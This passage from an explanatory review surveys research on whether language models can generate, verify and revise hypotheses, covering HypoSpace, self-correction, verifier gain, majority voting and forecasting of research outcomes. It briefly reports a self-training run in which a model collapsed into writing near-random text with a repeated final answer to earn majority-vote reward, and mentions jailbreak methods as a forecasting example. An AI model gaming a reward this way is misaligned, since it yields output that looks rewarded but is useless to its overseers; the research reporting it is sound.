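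Davey uses the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test to explain how we could know that a hypothesis will survive rivals nobody has thought of. A severe test is one that a hypothesis would very probably fail if it were false. For example, if the police can show that a killer was under six feet tall, they rule out every taller person without naming any of them. The physicist Jean Perrin used similar reasoning about Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. He argued that any cause outside the liquid would make the particles move in a coordinated way, and he found only uncoordinated motion. Davey concedes that a severe test may support a hypothesis so directly that inference to the best explanation is unnecessary.

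When a model's list of hypotheses omits the true one, the model can sometimes find it by thinking for longer. For example, it might think of a failing disk as the cause of a slow server. In harder cases, it needs outside evidence. If an engineer disconnects the server from the network and it is still slow, this rules out every cause that depends on current network traffic, including any the model never listed.

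### Privileging the hypothesis

A list can also include a candidate without good reason. *Privileging The Hypothesis*, by Vladimir_Nesov and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, describes police who have almost no clues to a murder in a town of a million people. A detective suggests that they consider one particular resident, Mortimer Q. Snodgrass. Yudkowsky uses "privileging the hypothesis" for the error of singling out a candidate before there is enough evidence to justify the attention.

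Most of the evidence needed in such a case goes toward reaching a shortlist. If one bit of evidence halves the number of suspects, getting from a million suspects to ten takes about 17 bits, and getting from ten to one takes only about three more. The detective named a suspect without those first 17 bits. Now suppose the police have three names chosen this way, only Snodgrass has brown hair, and a witness reports that the killer's hair was brown. If a third of the town has brown hair, the report raises the probability of Snodgrass's guilt only from one in a million to three in a million, even though Snodgrass looks guilty next to the other two.

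Claudius made a similar mistake when it explained its confusion as an April Fool's joke. Its only real evidence for a joke was the date, yet it did not look for other causes.

*How much can we learn from other people's guesses?* counters that an answer's presence among someone's first guesses is some evidence that it is correct. The evidence could be substantial when there are many possible answers. This is reasonable for a model that has learned from thousands of fault reports, since its first guess about why a server is slow is much better than a cause picked at random. How much better depends on how often its first guesses about similar problems have been right.

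### Counting the hypotheses that models miss

Most real problems have no complete list of possible explanations, so nobody can count the ones a model left out. In *HypoSpace*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by building three kinds of puzzle, all small enough for a computer to list every valid hypothesis.

- **Causal networks.** The model learns which parts of a system respond when someone disturbs each part, and proposes a diagram of arrows, without loops, that would produce those responses. Suppose disturbing A affects B and C, disturbing B affects only C, and disturbing C affects nothing else. There must be arrows from A to B and from B to C, but there may or may not be another directly from A to C. Two diagrams fit.
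- **Block structures.** The model sees from above which squares of a grid hold blocks, and proposes how high each stack is. With three occupied squares and a maximum height of three, 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 structures fit.
- **Genetic rules.** The model sees some combinations of two parents' traits and the offspring's trait, and proposes a logical expression that fits, such as "x and not y".

For most tests, Chen and colleagues asked the model for as many proposals as there were valid hypotheses. Validity is the share of proposals that fit the observations, and uniqueness is the share that do not repeat an earlier proposal. Recovery is the share of valid hypotheses that the model found. If a puzzle has ten valid hypotheses and a model proposes the same one ten times, it scores 100% on validity but 10% on uniqueness and recovery.

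On the first two kinds of puzzle, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 recovered at least 95% of the valid hypotheses even at the hardest of the original three levels. Chen and colleagues then gave these models larger puzzles. Every proposal was still valid, but recovery fell:

| Model | Causal networks (160 valid hypotheses) | Block structures (125 valid hypotheses) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.2% |
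| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok-4 | 57.7% | 79.2% |

If all 160 networks were equally likely to be correct, GPT-5's list would omit the correct one 29% of the time. Checking only whether its proposals fit the data would reveal no problem.

### Why repeated sampling misses so much

Chen and colleagues explain the shortfall with a short calculation. Suppose a model proposes hypothesis h with probability p(h) on each try, and that the tries are independent. The probability of missing h in all N tries is (1 − p(h))^N, so the expected number of different hypotheses found is the sum, over all of them, of

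1 − (1 − p(h))^N

Now suppose that K favourites share a total probability of α. They can contribute at most K to the sum. Each of the others contributes at most N × p(h), and their probabilities add up to 1 − α. Therefore

expected number found ≤ K + N(1 − α)

If five hypotheses hold 95% of the probability, 100 samples will contain at most 5 + 100 × 0.05 = 10 different hypotheses on average. If the remaining 5% is split equally among 95 others, finding half of them would take about 1,300 samples. Sharpening, which shifts probability towards a model's most likely answers, increases α and so makes this problem worse.

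The calculation does not fully account for the results in the table. The prompt included the model's earlier proposals, so the tries were not independent, and a model that used the list perfectly would never have repeated itself. Picking 160 times at random from the 160 networks, with each equally likely every time, would find about 63% of them on average. Five of the six results in the table are better than this. The models seem to have made some use of their earlier proposals, but they did not keep track of them well enough to avoid repeats.

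### The genetic rules

This task was much harder. At the task's top level, GPT-5 recovered 48% of the valid expressions and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 47%. Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1, Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B recovered between 11% and 37%. GPT-4o had the highest validity of the seven, 68%, but it repeated itself so often that it recovered only 14%. The stronger models repeated themselves less, but they also broke the rules of the task or proposed expressions that did not fit.

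None of the seven models found a single valid expression with four or five logical operators ("and", "or", "not"). At least 96% of their valid proposals had three or fewer. In a separate test with one observation and 40 valid expressions, Chen and colleagues asked three models to explain their reasoning. GPT-4o found nine expressions and wrote that it had covered all the possibilities. Grok-4 found 22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23, and both wrote that they had stopped because they had listed enough.

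The scores overstate how much some of these omissions matter. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so an output can depend on them in only 2⁴ = 16 ways. Any list of more than 16 expressions must therefore include some that always give the same output as each other, such as "x" and "x or (x and y)". Chen and colleagues count these as different mechanisms, but no observation of the inputs and output could distinguish them, so a model that lists only the shorter one loses no predictions.

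### Attempts to widen the search

Raising a model's temperature can make its output more varied by giving less probable tokens a better chance of being chosen. On the hardest genetic puzzles, this did not reliably improve recovery. At temperatures of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0, GPT-4o's recovery was 9%, 14% and 11%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 46%, 50% and 50%. Tripling the number of samples changed recovery by less than two points for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, but Gemini's fell from about 47% to 37%. Extra samples can't remove hypotheses already found, so the runs must have differed in some other way.

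Chen and colleagues also tried complexity-stratified decoding, which means asking separately for hypotheses with no operators, then with one, and so on up the levels of complexity. Their percentages correspond to a puzzle with 78 valid expressions, 29 of which have more than three operators. With the usual prompt, no model found any of those 29.

| Model | Found with the usual prompt (of 78) | Found level by level (of 78) | Complex ones found level by level (of 29) |
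|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 24 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 22 | 0 |
| Grok-4 | 26 | 29 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 | 20 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Four models found more hypotheses, and three, including the two that had done best, found fewer. The gains depended on Chen and colleagues dividing the requests among the levels in proportion to the number of valid hypotheses at each, which a real investigator would not know.

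Some models did better on a small real case. Chen and colleagues used data on whether yeast cells survived when biologists disabled one or two of six genes. GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every rule that fit the data, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 86%. Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B found none. The scores are all multiples of one seventh, so there were probably only seven rules to find. Each experimental result had shortened the list of possible rules, and the result for one pair of genes, whose joint loss killed the cells, shortened it far more than the others.

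### Do models find the simplest explanation?

A model may not need a complete list of hypotheses if it can find the ones most worth considering. One guide is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better when other things are equal. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) tested models on invented worlds, each a hierarchy of made-up categories such as "wumpus". They hid some of the facts about each world, gave the model observations that those facts would explain, and asked it to propose the missing facts.

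A version with real animals shows how Sun and Saparov scored the answers. Suppose the three hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, that all mammals are hairy and that all rodents are mammals. A model proposes the first two, but replaces the third with "all rats are mammals" and "all squirrels are mammals", and adds "all cats are hairy". Its answer explains every observation, so it counts towards "weak accuracy", but not towards "strong accuracy", which requires exactly the hidden facts. A finer measure, quality, is based on how often each hypothesis is used to explain the observations. The model's five hypotheses are used ten times in all, an average of two, while the three hidden facts are used nine times, an average of three. The answer's quality is the ratio of these averages, 2/3 or 0.67.

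With one hidden fact and the shallowest trees, the models scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy. With several hidden facts, adding one level to the tree cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for every model compared except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. The reasoning models o3 and GPT-5.4 did better than the older Llama 3 70B. They explained nearly all the observations in the shallower trees but matched the hidden facts noticeably less often, and they did worse as the trees got deeper.

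Models made some basic errors, such as reversing a rule ("all mammals are cats") or offering an observation as its own explanation. Giving them eight worked examples helped somewhat when the examples were as complex as the test question, but simple examples made no significant difference. Training Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on similar puzzles raised its strong accuracy by 11 points on the shallowest trees and by only 1.5 on the deepest.

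These results can be consistent with *HypoSpace*, where models strongly preferred simple hypotheses, because the two papers measure simplicity differently. Chen and colleagues count the operators in a single expression, whereas Sun and Saparov reward a small set of general rules that explains everything. "All rats are mammals" is as short as "all rodents are mammals", but it explains less, so the model needs more rules like it. Models may favour statements that are easy to produce, whether or not these add up to a simple explanation. Sun and Saparov also built their worlds so that the simplest explanation was the intended one, but in the real world the simplest explanation may be wrong.

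### Generating a diagnosis or picking one

If missing candidates are a large part of the problem, models should do much better when someone else supplies the list. Salimi and colleagues compared models with and without a supplied list on DDXPlus, a set of medical cases. When GPT-5.4 ranked diagnoses from a list, the correct one was in its top three 98.7% of the time. When it had to think of three diagnoses itself, the figure was 63.0%. Much weaker models showed similar drops, from 96.7% to 59.0% for GPT-4o and from 70.0% to 32.0% for Qwen2.5 3B.

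Part of this difference comes from the format. When a list of ten diagnoses includes the right one, random guessing would put it in the top three 30% of the time. Strict grading may also have rejected some of the models' own diagnoses that were nearly right.

The contrast was less clear on two sets of everyday puzzles, ART and e-CARE. In ART, the model has to explain what happened between two events. GPT-5.4 picked the better of the supplied explanations 87.2% of the time, and a judge preferred its own explanations to human-written ones in 71.3% of comparisons. These figures measure different things, so they can't be used to tell which task is harder. Salimi and colleagues call for tests in which a model generates candidates and then chooses among them, so that researchers can see which stage goes wrong. In the medical cases, at least, many errors came before any choice. Under the strict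 grading, none of GPT-5.4's three diagnoses was correct in 37% of cases, so reordering them could not have helped.

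## Can a model pick the right answer from its own candidates?

If the right answer is among a model's candidates, the model still has to pick it out. It can judge its answers one at a time (self-verification), reread and revise an answer without outside evidence (intrinsic self-correction), or produce many answers and choose the most common one. Researchers usually test these methods on problems with known answers so they can count how often the model chose correctly.

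### Hidden help in the early results

Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it. Some of the original results, reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), show large gains on tasks scored by preference. GPT-4's refined dialogue replies, for example, won 74.6% of comparisons, against 25.4% for its first drafts. Gains on reasoning tasks were more modest. Later in 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that when a model reconsidered its reasoning without outside feedback, its accuracy often failed to improve and sometimes fell.

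Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), traced many of the good results to hidden help, which in some experiments was the answer key. In a method called RCI, the model revised an answer only if it was wrong, so it could not spoil a right one. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a second pass spoils 10% of the right answers and repairs 20% of the wrong ones. The model loses seven right answers and gains six, so its score falls to 69. If it revises only the wrong answers, its score rises to 76.

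Other experiments used a worse prompt for the first answer than for the revision. In some Self-Refine tasks, the first prompt included worked examples with the wrong labels, while the revision prompt had proper instructions. The second draft could then be better simply because its instructions were better. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown a model correcting itself in general tasks, under fair conditions, with only its own feedback. They made an exception for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

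In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested GPT-4's ability to produce right answers separately from its ability to recognise them. They used the June 2023 version of the model and 100 puzzles of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model makes 24 from four numbers. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to restack blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the words disguised.

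| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 criticises and revises | A program checks up to 15 answers | Most common of 15 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 28% | 6% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 40% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 68% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 9% | 4% |

For the fourth column, GPT-4 answered the same question repeatedly until a program that checks answers against the rules accepted one. GPT-4 could evidently produce many more right answers than it could pick out. Self-criticism helped only in Blocksworld, and it helped less there than the program did. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes worked out that an expression equalled 24 but still marked it wrong.

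### Verifier gain

In a separate test, GPT-4 judged whether 500 colourings were valid. It was right 72% of the time, mainly because most of the colourings were invalid and it rejected 470 of the 500, including 113 of the 118 valid ones. Only five of the 30 it accepted were valid, or 17%, compared with 24% of all the colourings.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, therefore measure a judge by its verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share of all answers that are correct. This is the simplest version of the generation–verification gap, but they also apply it when one model judges another's answers. For GPT-4's colourings, the gain is about −7 percentage points.

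Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 right ones and 24 wrong ones, so 54/78 = 69% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 9 points. If the judge accepts 85% of the wrong answers instead, it accepts 34 of them, so 54/88 = 61% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of only about 1 point.

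A judge's approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers the judge accepts divided by the share of wrong answers it accepts. This ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 for the first judge and 0.9/0.85 = 1.06 for the second. A strict judge that rejects many right answers can still be useful if it rejects a larger share of the wrong ones and the model can keep trying. Verifier gain assumes unlimited tries. Lu and colleagues tested whether it also predicts results with only a few, using 144 solver-judge pairs. The solver kept answering until the judge accepted an answer or the tries ran out. The predictions were noticeably better with a limit of ten tries than with three.

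The full study covers 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine benchmarks ranging from Sudoku and matrix multiplication to graduate-level science. Models judged their own answers, those of other models in the same family (such as different sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3), and those of models from other families. They gained least from judging their own answers and most from judging other families' answers. Models that were better at solving problems were no better at filtering their own solutions, and were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own or came from a model in the same family.

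To find out why, Lu and colleagues measured how similar the solver's and the judge's solutions were by converting each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and comparing the lists. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. This would be expected if a judge approves reasoning that looks like its own, or if similar models make the same mistakes.

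The gains were also larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and school or competition mathematics than for factual questions, which matches the earlier results on Sudoku and trivia. Gains were small for matrix multiplication too, since there is no obvious shortcut for checking a product.

### Why reasoning models gain least from checking themselves

Self-verification gave almost no gain for Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the two families with the strongest reasoning training. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen models before and after such training. The trained models solved many more problems, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers. Their gain from self-verification fell, while their gain from judging other families' answers rose.

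One explanation is that reasoning models already check their work while they solve a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right without checking, but it catches and repairs 20 of its 40 errors while solving them, which raises its score to 80. If it runs the same check again at the end, it will approve the remaining 20 errors, because the check already missed them. Its verifier gain is then zero, even though checking raised its score by 20 points.

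*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes a related "error depth hypothesis", that strong models make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to fix. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of a DeepSeek model's, which more often came from setting up the problem wrongly. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds of reflection, while the DeepSeek model stopped improving after one round, with 20% corrected.

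The evidence from phrases is only suggestive, because it comes from comparing four model families that differ in many other ways, and a model can write "wait" without checking anything. A preference for familiar reasoning would also produce low gains. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by stopping a reasoning model from checking as it solves and seeing whether a check at the end then becomes useful. Either explanation is a reason not to rely on a reasoning model's approval of its own finished answer.

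### When a second pass helps

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) studied which tasks suit self-correction by asking five models to answer questions and then revise their answers without outside feedback. In one task, SAT, the model must choose which variables are true so that every clause of a logical formula holds, for example both "A or not B" and "B or C". As with a Sudoku, checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The other tasks in the table are multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge.

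| Model | SAT, before and after | BBEH, before and after | Humanity's Last Exam, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview; 2.5 for the last column) | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

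Every model improved on SAT, and revision changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of the problems. On BBEH, the average gain was larger for the kinds of problem whose answers other models rated as easier to verify. This fits the exception Kamoi and colleagues made.

The gains on Humanity's Last Exam look less like correction and more like guessing again. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the questions right at first. After revising, it kept the right answer on only 2.5% of the questions and dropped it on 8.5%, about three quarters of those it had gotten right. It then found right answers on another 11%. In Codenames, a word game, it changed its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with methods such as sampling several answers, so their results do not show that revision is the best use of the extra computation.

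In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) tested the idea that models asked to revise an answer simply guess again. People and models each answered a question, then saw their answer again and could change it. On four-option mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while that of the five main models (Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1) hardly changed. For four of the models, revising was statistically indistinguishable from answering afresh, and Claude did slightly worse when revising. When guessing a film reviewer's rating from the review, all five models made larger errors after revising, while people made smaller ones. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, showed the same pattern.

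Tao and colleagues attribute this to the information-theoretic limit on what a model can learn from its own text. That limit can't be the whole explanation, because the people also received no external information and still improved. Most of the models also improved substantially on SAT. The experiment is better evidence that these models revised poorly than that revision without outside evidence must fail.

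### When to keep the first answer

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 models on three tasks: yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K), and questions about whether correlations imply a cause (Corr2Cause). Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task, including 20 of the 28 for BoolQ.

Zhang separates two rates. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it spoils. If A is the accuracy of the first answers, then

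change in accuracy = (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate

Revision therefore pays only if A is below recovery ÷ (recovery + harm). Two of Zhang's cases have the same recovery rate but opposite results:

| | Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K | Llama 3.1 70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of first answers | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Recovery rate | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Harm rate | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Accuracy below which revision pays | 65% | 87% |
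| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

The larger model changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones, but it started with so many right answers that it still lost more than it gained by revising. A more accurate model therefore has to be more selective about which answers it revises.

A first-attempt score of 17.4% is surprisingly low for school mathematics, and some of the improvement may have nothing to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) points out that a grading program has to extract an answer from the model's text, and may succeed more often on the second attempt. For example, on the first attempt the model may have run out of tokens before stating an answer, or copied a placeholder instead of filling it in. Zhang counts unreadable answers as wrong, so a revision that only made an answer readable could be counted as a correction.

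The wording of the revision request also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral prompt lowered it the least. The prompts that pushed hardest for a change added more new errors than corrections.

Zhang then trained simple programs ("gates") to decide from the first answer whether revising it was worthwhile, using signals such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 80.8% to 72.3% when it revised every answer but reached 86.0% with a gate. On Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B rose from 56.1% to 83.7% when it revised every answer, but with a gate it scored 56.1%, the same as with no revision. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records do not show that the evaluation data were independent of the choices made in building the gates.

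### What happens over several rounds

If a model can't reliably improve an answer in one pass, more passes may make it worse. *Contextual Drag* (2026) studied how errors in a model's context lead it to make similar errors later. GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI reasoning model and one of the most strongly affected, gradually lost accuracy when it refined its answers over several rounds. When it instead produced separate solutions, without earlier mistakes in its context, and took the most common answer, its accuracy rose steadily.

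In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tried to limit this effect by having a model write its reasoning in separate steps. If the model judges its answer wrong, it looks for the first bad step, discards everything from that step on, and continues from there. They tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-OSS families. When they used an answer key to tell the models which answers were wrong, accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points. Restarting from error-free reasoning worked 2.7 times as often as restarting from reasoning that still contained an error.

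Without the answer key, the models had to judge which of their answers were wrong. Over successive rounds, they flagged a larger share of the wrong answers but approved a smaller share of the right ones. This decline is partly a selection effect, because the process stops once the model approves an answer, and later rounds include only answers it has not approved. Suppose a model always recognises the right answer to 75 problems and never recognises it for another 25. In the first round, it approves 75% of its right answers. In the second, only the 25 difficult problems remain, and it approves none. The model's judgement has not changed, but the right answers still in the loop are at real risk of being changed to wrong ones.

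Overall, the models corrected 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. Samanta and colleagues describe this as fixing more than it breaks. By Zhang's formula, a model with these rates fixes more answers than it breaks only if its first answers are right less than about 73% of the time.

### Changing who seems to have written the mistake

A chat program labels each piece of text with a role, such as the user, a tool or the model itself. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026; not the *HypoSpace* group) tested whether this label affects how a model treats an error. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and kept the problems where the model went on without objecting. They then told the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a message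 from the user, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

Llama 3.3 70B never pointed out the false arithmetic claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but did so in 87% of cases when the same claim appeared as a memory. For Qwen2.5-72B, the rate rose from 17% to 70%. The best label raised the rate significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 points. Repetition alone does not explain the increase, since repeating the claim inside Qwen's own reasoning added only about 7 points. Telling the model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors did not help.

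The models' final answers did not change significantly, because they often worked out the right result without mentioning the false claim. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models could check the claim but had not learned to reject a line of their own reasoning. With only 30 problems per combination, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on the answers. The researchers also wrote the errors themselves instead of using ones the models had made. Models that already flagged most errors, including some reasoning models, had less to gain from relabelling, and DeepSeek-R1 caught every error regardless of its label. Outside an experiment, someone would have to find the suspicious claim before relabelling it.

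Even so, flagging matters when other people or programs will read the reasoning later, because an unchallenged error may look like an established fact. Chen and colleagues also found that a new label is weak protection. Qwen2.5-72B adopted a false claim from memory in 3.3% of cases by default, but in 70% when the prompt told it to treat the memory as true and not verify it. These claims involved sums that the model could redo, whereas Claudius could not check by calculation whether the meeting in its notes had taken place.

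### Majority voting

In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the model answers a question many times and a program picks the most common final answer. The method relies on agreement instead of verification, so the model never has to judge an answer. It works when the model's errors are split among different wrong answers and the right answer is more common than any one of them. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the right answer will win a large enough vote even though most individual answers are wrong.

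Voting, like other forms of sharpening, fails when the model tends to repeat the same mistake. Suppose there are 100 questions with two possible answers each. On 60 of them the model chooses the right answer 70% of the time, and on the other 40 a common misconception leads it to choose the wrong answer 70% of the time. A single answer is right 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54% of the time. With 15 votes, the more likely answer wins about 95% of the time, so overall accuracy rises to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 59%. But accuracy on the 40 questions with the misconception falls from 30% to 5%. More votes can't raise overall accuracy above 60%, and the winning margins on those 40 questions will look just as large as on the rest.

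Voting also relies on correct answers matching each other. This may be why it did not help GPT-4 on graph colouring, where a graph can have many valid colourings and correct answers can therefore split the vote.

Shared errors become a bigger problem when a developer trains a model on its own votes, one of the methods that He and colleagues saw collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B solve each problem 32 times and rewarded every solution that agreed with the majority. At first this worked about as well as training on the true answers, and at its best it roughly doubled the model's score on new problems. On one large set of problems, however, performance peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had learned to write near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question,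 which earned the full reward because its answers to each problem matched.

### Improving the check without new facts

Chain-of-Verification, which Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced in 2023, is meant to keep a draft from influencing its own review. Suppose a model has listed some politicians born in New York. The model writes a question to check each one ("Where was this person born?"), answers the questions without seeing the draft, and compares the answers with the list. Kamoi and colleagues count such lists among the few tasks that suit self-correction, because checking each item is easier than producing the whole list.

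The measured benefits on reasoning problems are smaller. When Samanta and colleagues adapted the method, the models flagged 59% of wrong answers, up from 55%, and left the same share of right answers alone as before. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger gains, averaged over several models. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, Chain-of-Verification raised accuracy from 18.6% to 37.4%, and Self-Refine raised it to 40.7%. But GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25%. The lower starting score suggests a problem with the prompt or with reading the answers, which the second pass may have partly repaired. On school mathematics, Chain-of-Verification raised the score from 86.5% to 92.2%, but asking the models to reason step by step gave 92.0%.

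Another option is to use a judge from a different model family, which gave the largest verifier gains in the study by Lu and colleagues. The judge makes no new observation of the problem, but its training is different, so it may not make the same mistakes as the solver. Its verdict therefore gives the solver a weak kind of outside evidence. This benefit shrinks if the two models are too similar. If both learned the same misconception from similar text, the judge would approve the solver's mistake. The judge also has no more information than the solver about facts specific to the case, such as whether last night's backups ran.

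Developers can also train models to check themselves. Kamoi and colleagues found that this works with enough data, though many of the methods they surveyed used more than 100,000 examples of feedback. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues developed SCoRe, which trains self-correction through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results.

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to check its own answers without an answer key. The model solves each problem 32 times, and the training treats the most common answer as right and the least common as wrong. The model learns to tell them apart by examining the reasoning. If it rejects the majority answer to a problem, the training drops that problem, which gives some protection against confident mistakes shared across attempts. When Qwen3-1.7B was trained this way, the share of majority answers that were correct rose from 75%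 to 88%, while with voting alone it stayed around 70%.

After training, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging its own answers on MATH500, a set of competition problems, rose from 54.0% to 86.5%. Much of this gain came from better answers, since the model's first attempts were right 50.1% of the time before training and 76.8% after. A judge that approved every answer would have had those same accuracies. The model beat that judge by about 4 points before training and 10 points after. Checking and revising its answers then raised the trained model's score from 76.8% to 79.6%, whereas a model trained on votes alone gained only 0.4 points from the same procedure.

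On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the trained model got 14.6% of its first attempts right and judged 58.8% of them correctly. Before training, it judged only 12.9% correctly because it approved nearly everything. Rejecting every answer would have been correct about 85% of the time, so the trained model was still approving many wrong solutions.

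## Can models rank hypotheses that only an experiment could settle?

A research idea does not contain everything needed to check it, whereas a solution to a competition problem does, even if a model checks it badly. Suppose two teams each propose a way to stop a chatbot from helping with dangerous requests. Nobody can find out which works better by rereading the proposals, so someone has to try both methods. A model can still pick the better method more often than chance if it has learned how similar methods turned out.

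Such a forecast provides a prior probability but does not test the hypothesis. Suppose a model's forecasts of this kind have been right 77% of the time, and it now forecasts that method A will beat method B. The odds on A are 0.77/0.23, or about 3.3 to 1. Someone then runs an experiment that identifies the better method 95% of the time, and method B wins. This result multiplies the odds on A by 0.05/0.95, which lowers the probability that A is better to about 15%. Asking the model again adds no evidence, so it would not have had this effect.

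### Learning from past results

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) turned published papers into a forecasting test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. Each question describes two ideas with the same goal, such as two methods of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules, and asks which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. Both results come from the same paper, which reduces the risk that a difference in setup decided the winner. They used 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing, and students checked the test pairs against the original papers.

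The system first searches for earlier papers on related methods and summarises them. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then picks the winner of each pair. Wen and colleagues had fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the outcomes of past pairs. They tested it on each new pair in both orders and counted its answer as correct only if it picked the right idea both times. With the search, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9% before fine-tuning and 77.0% after. When the researchers instead trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only reasoning that had led to right answers, it scored 48.0%.

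Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. A model that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders on only 25% of the pairs. If GPT-4.1 chose the same hypothesis in both orders on, say, 75% of the pairs, it was right on 69% of those.

The researchers also compared the trained system with human experts on 45 pairs of ideas about language models. Five experts with relevant backgrounds judged each pair, taking about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Using only the best expert on each topic, picked after the fact, would have raised the human score to 27 pairs (60.0%). The experts clearly found the task hard, but 45 pairs are too few to show how large the system's advantage is.

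### Leakage and shortcuts

The system might have scored well because it had access to the results. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues made sure at least one idea in each test pair appeared after 1 June 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ends. They limited the search to papers from before that date and left results out of the descriptions.

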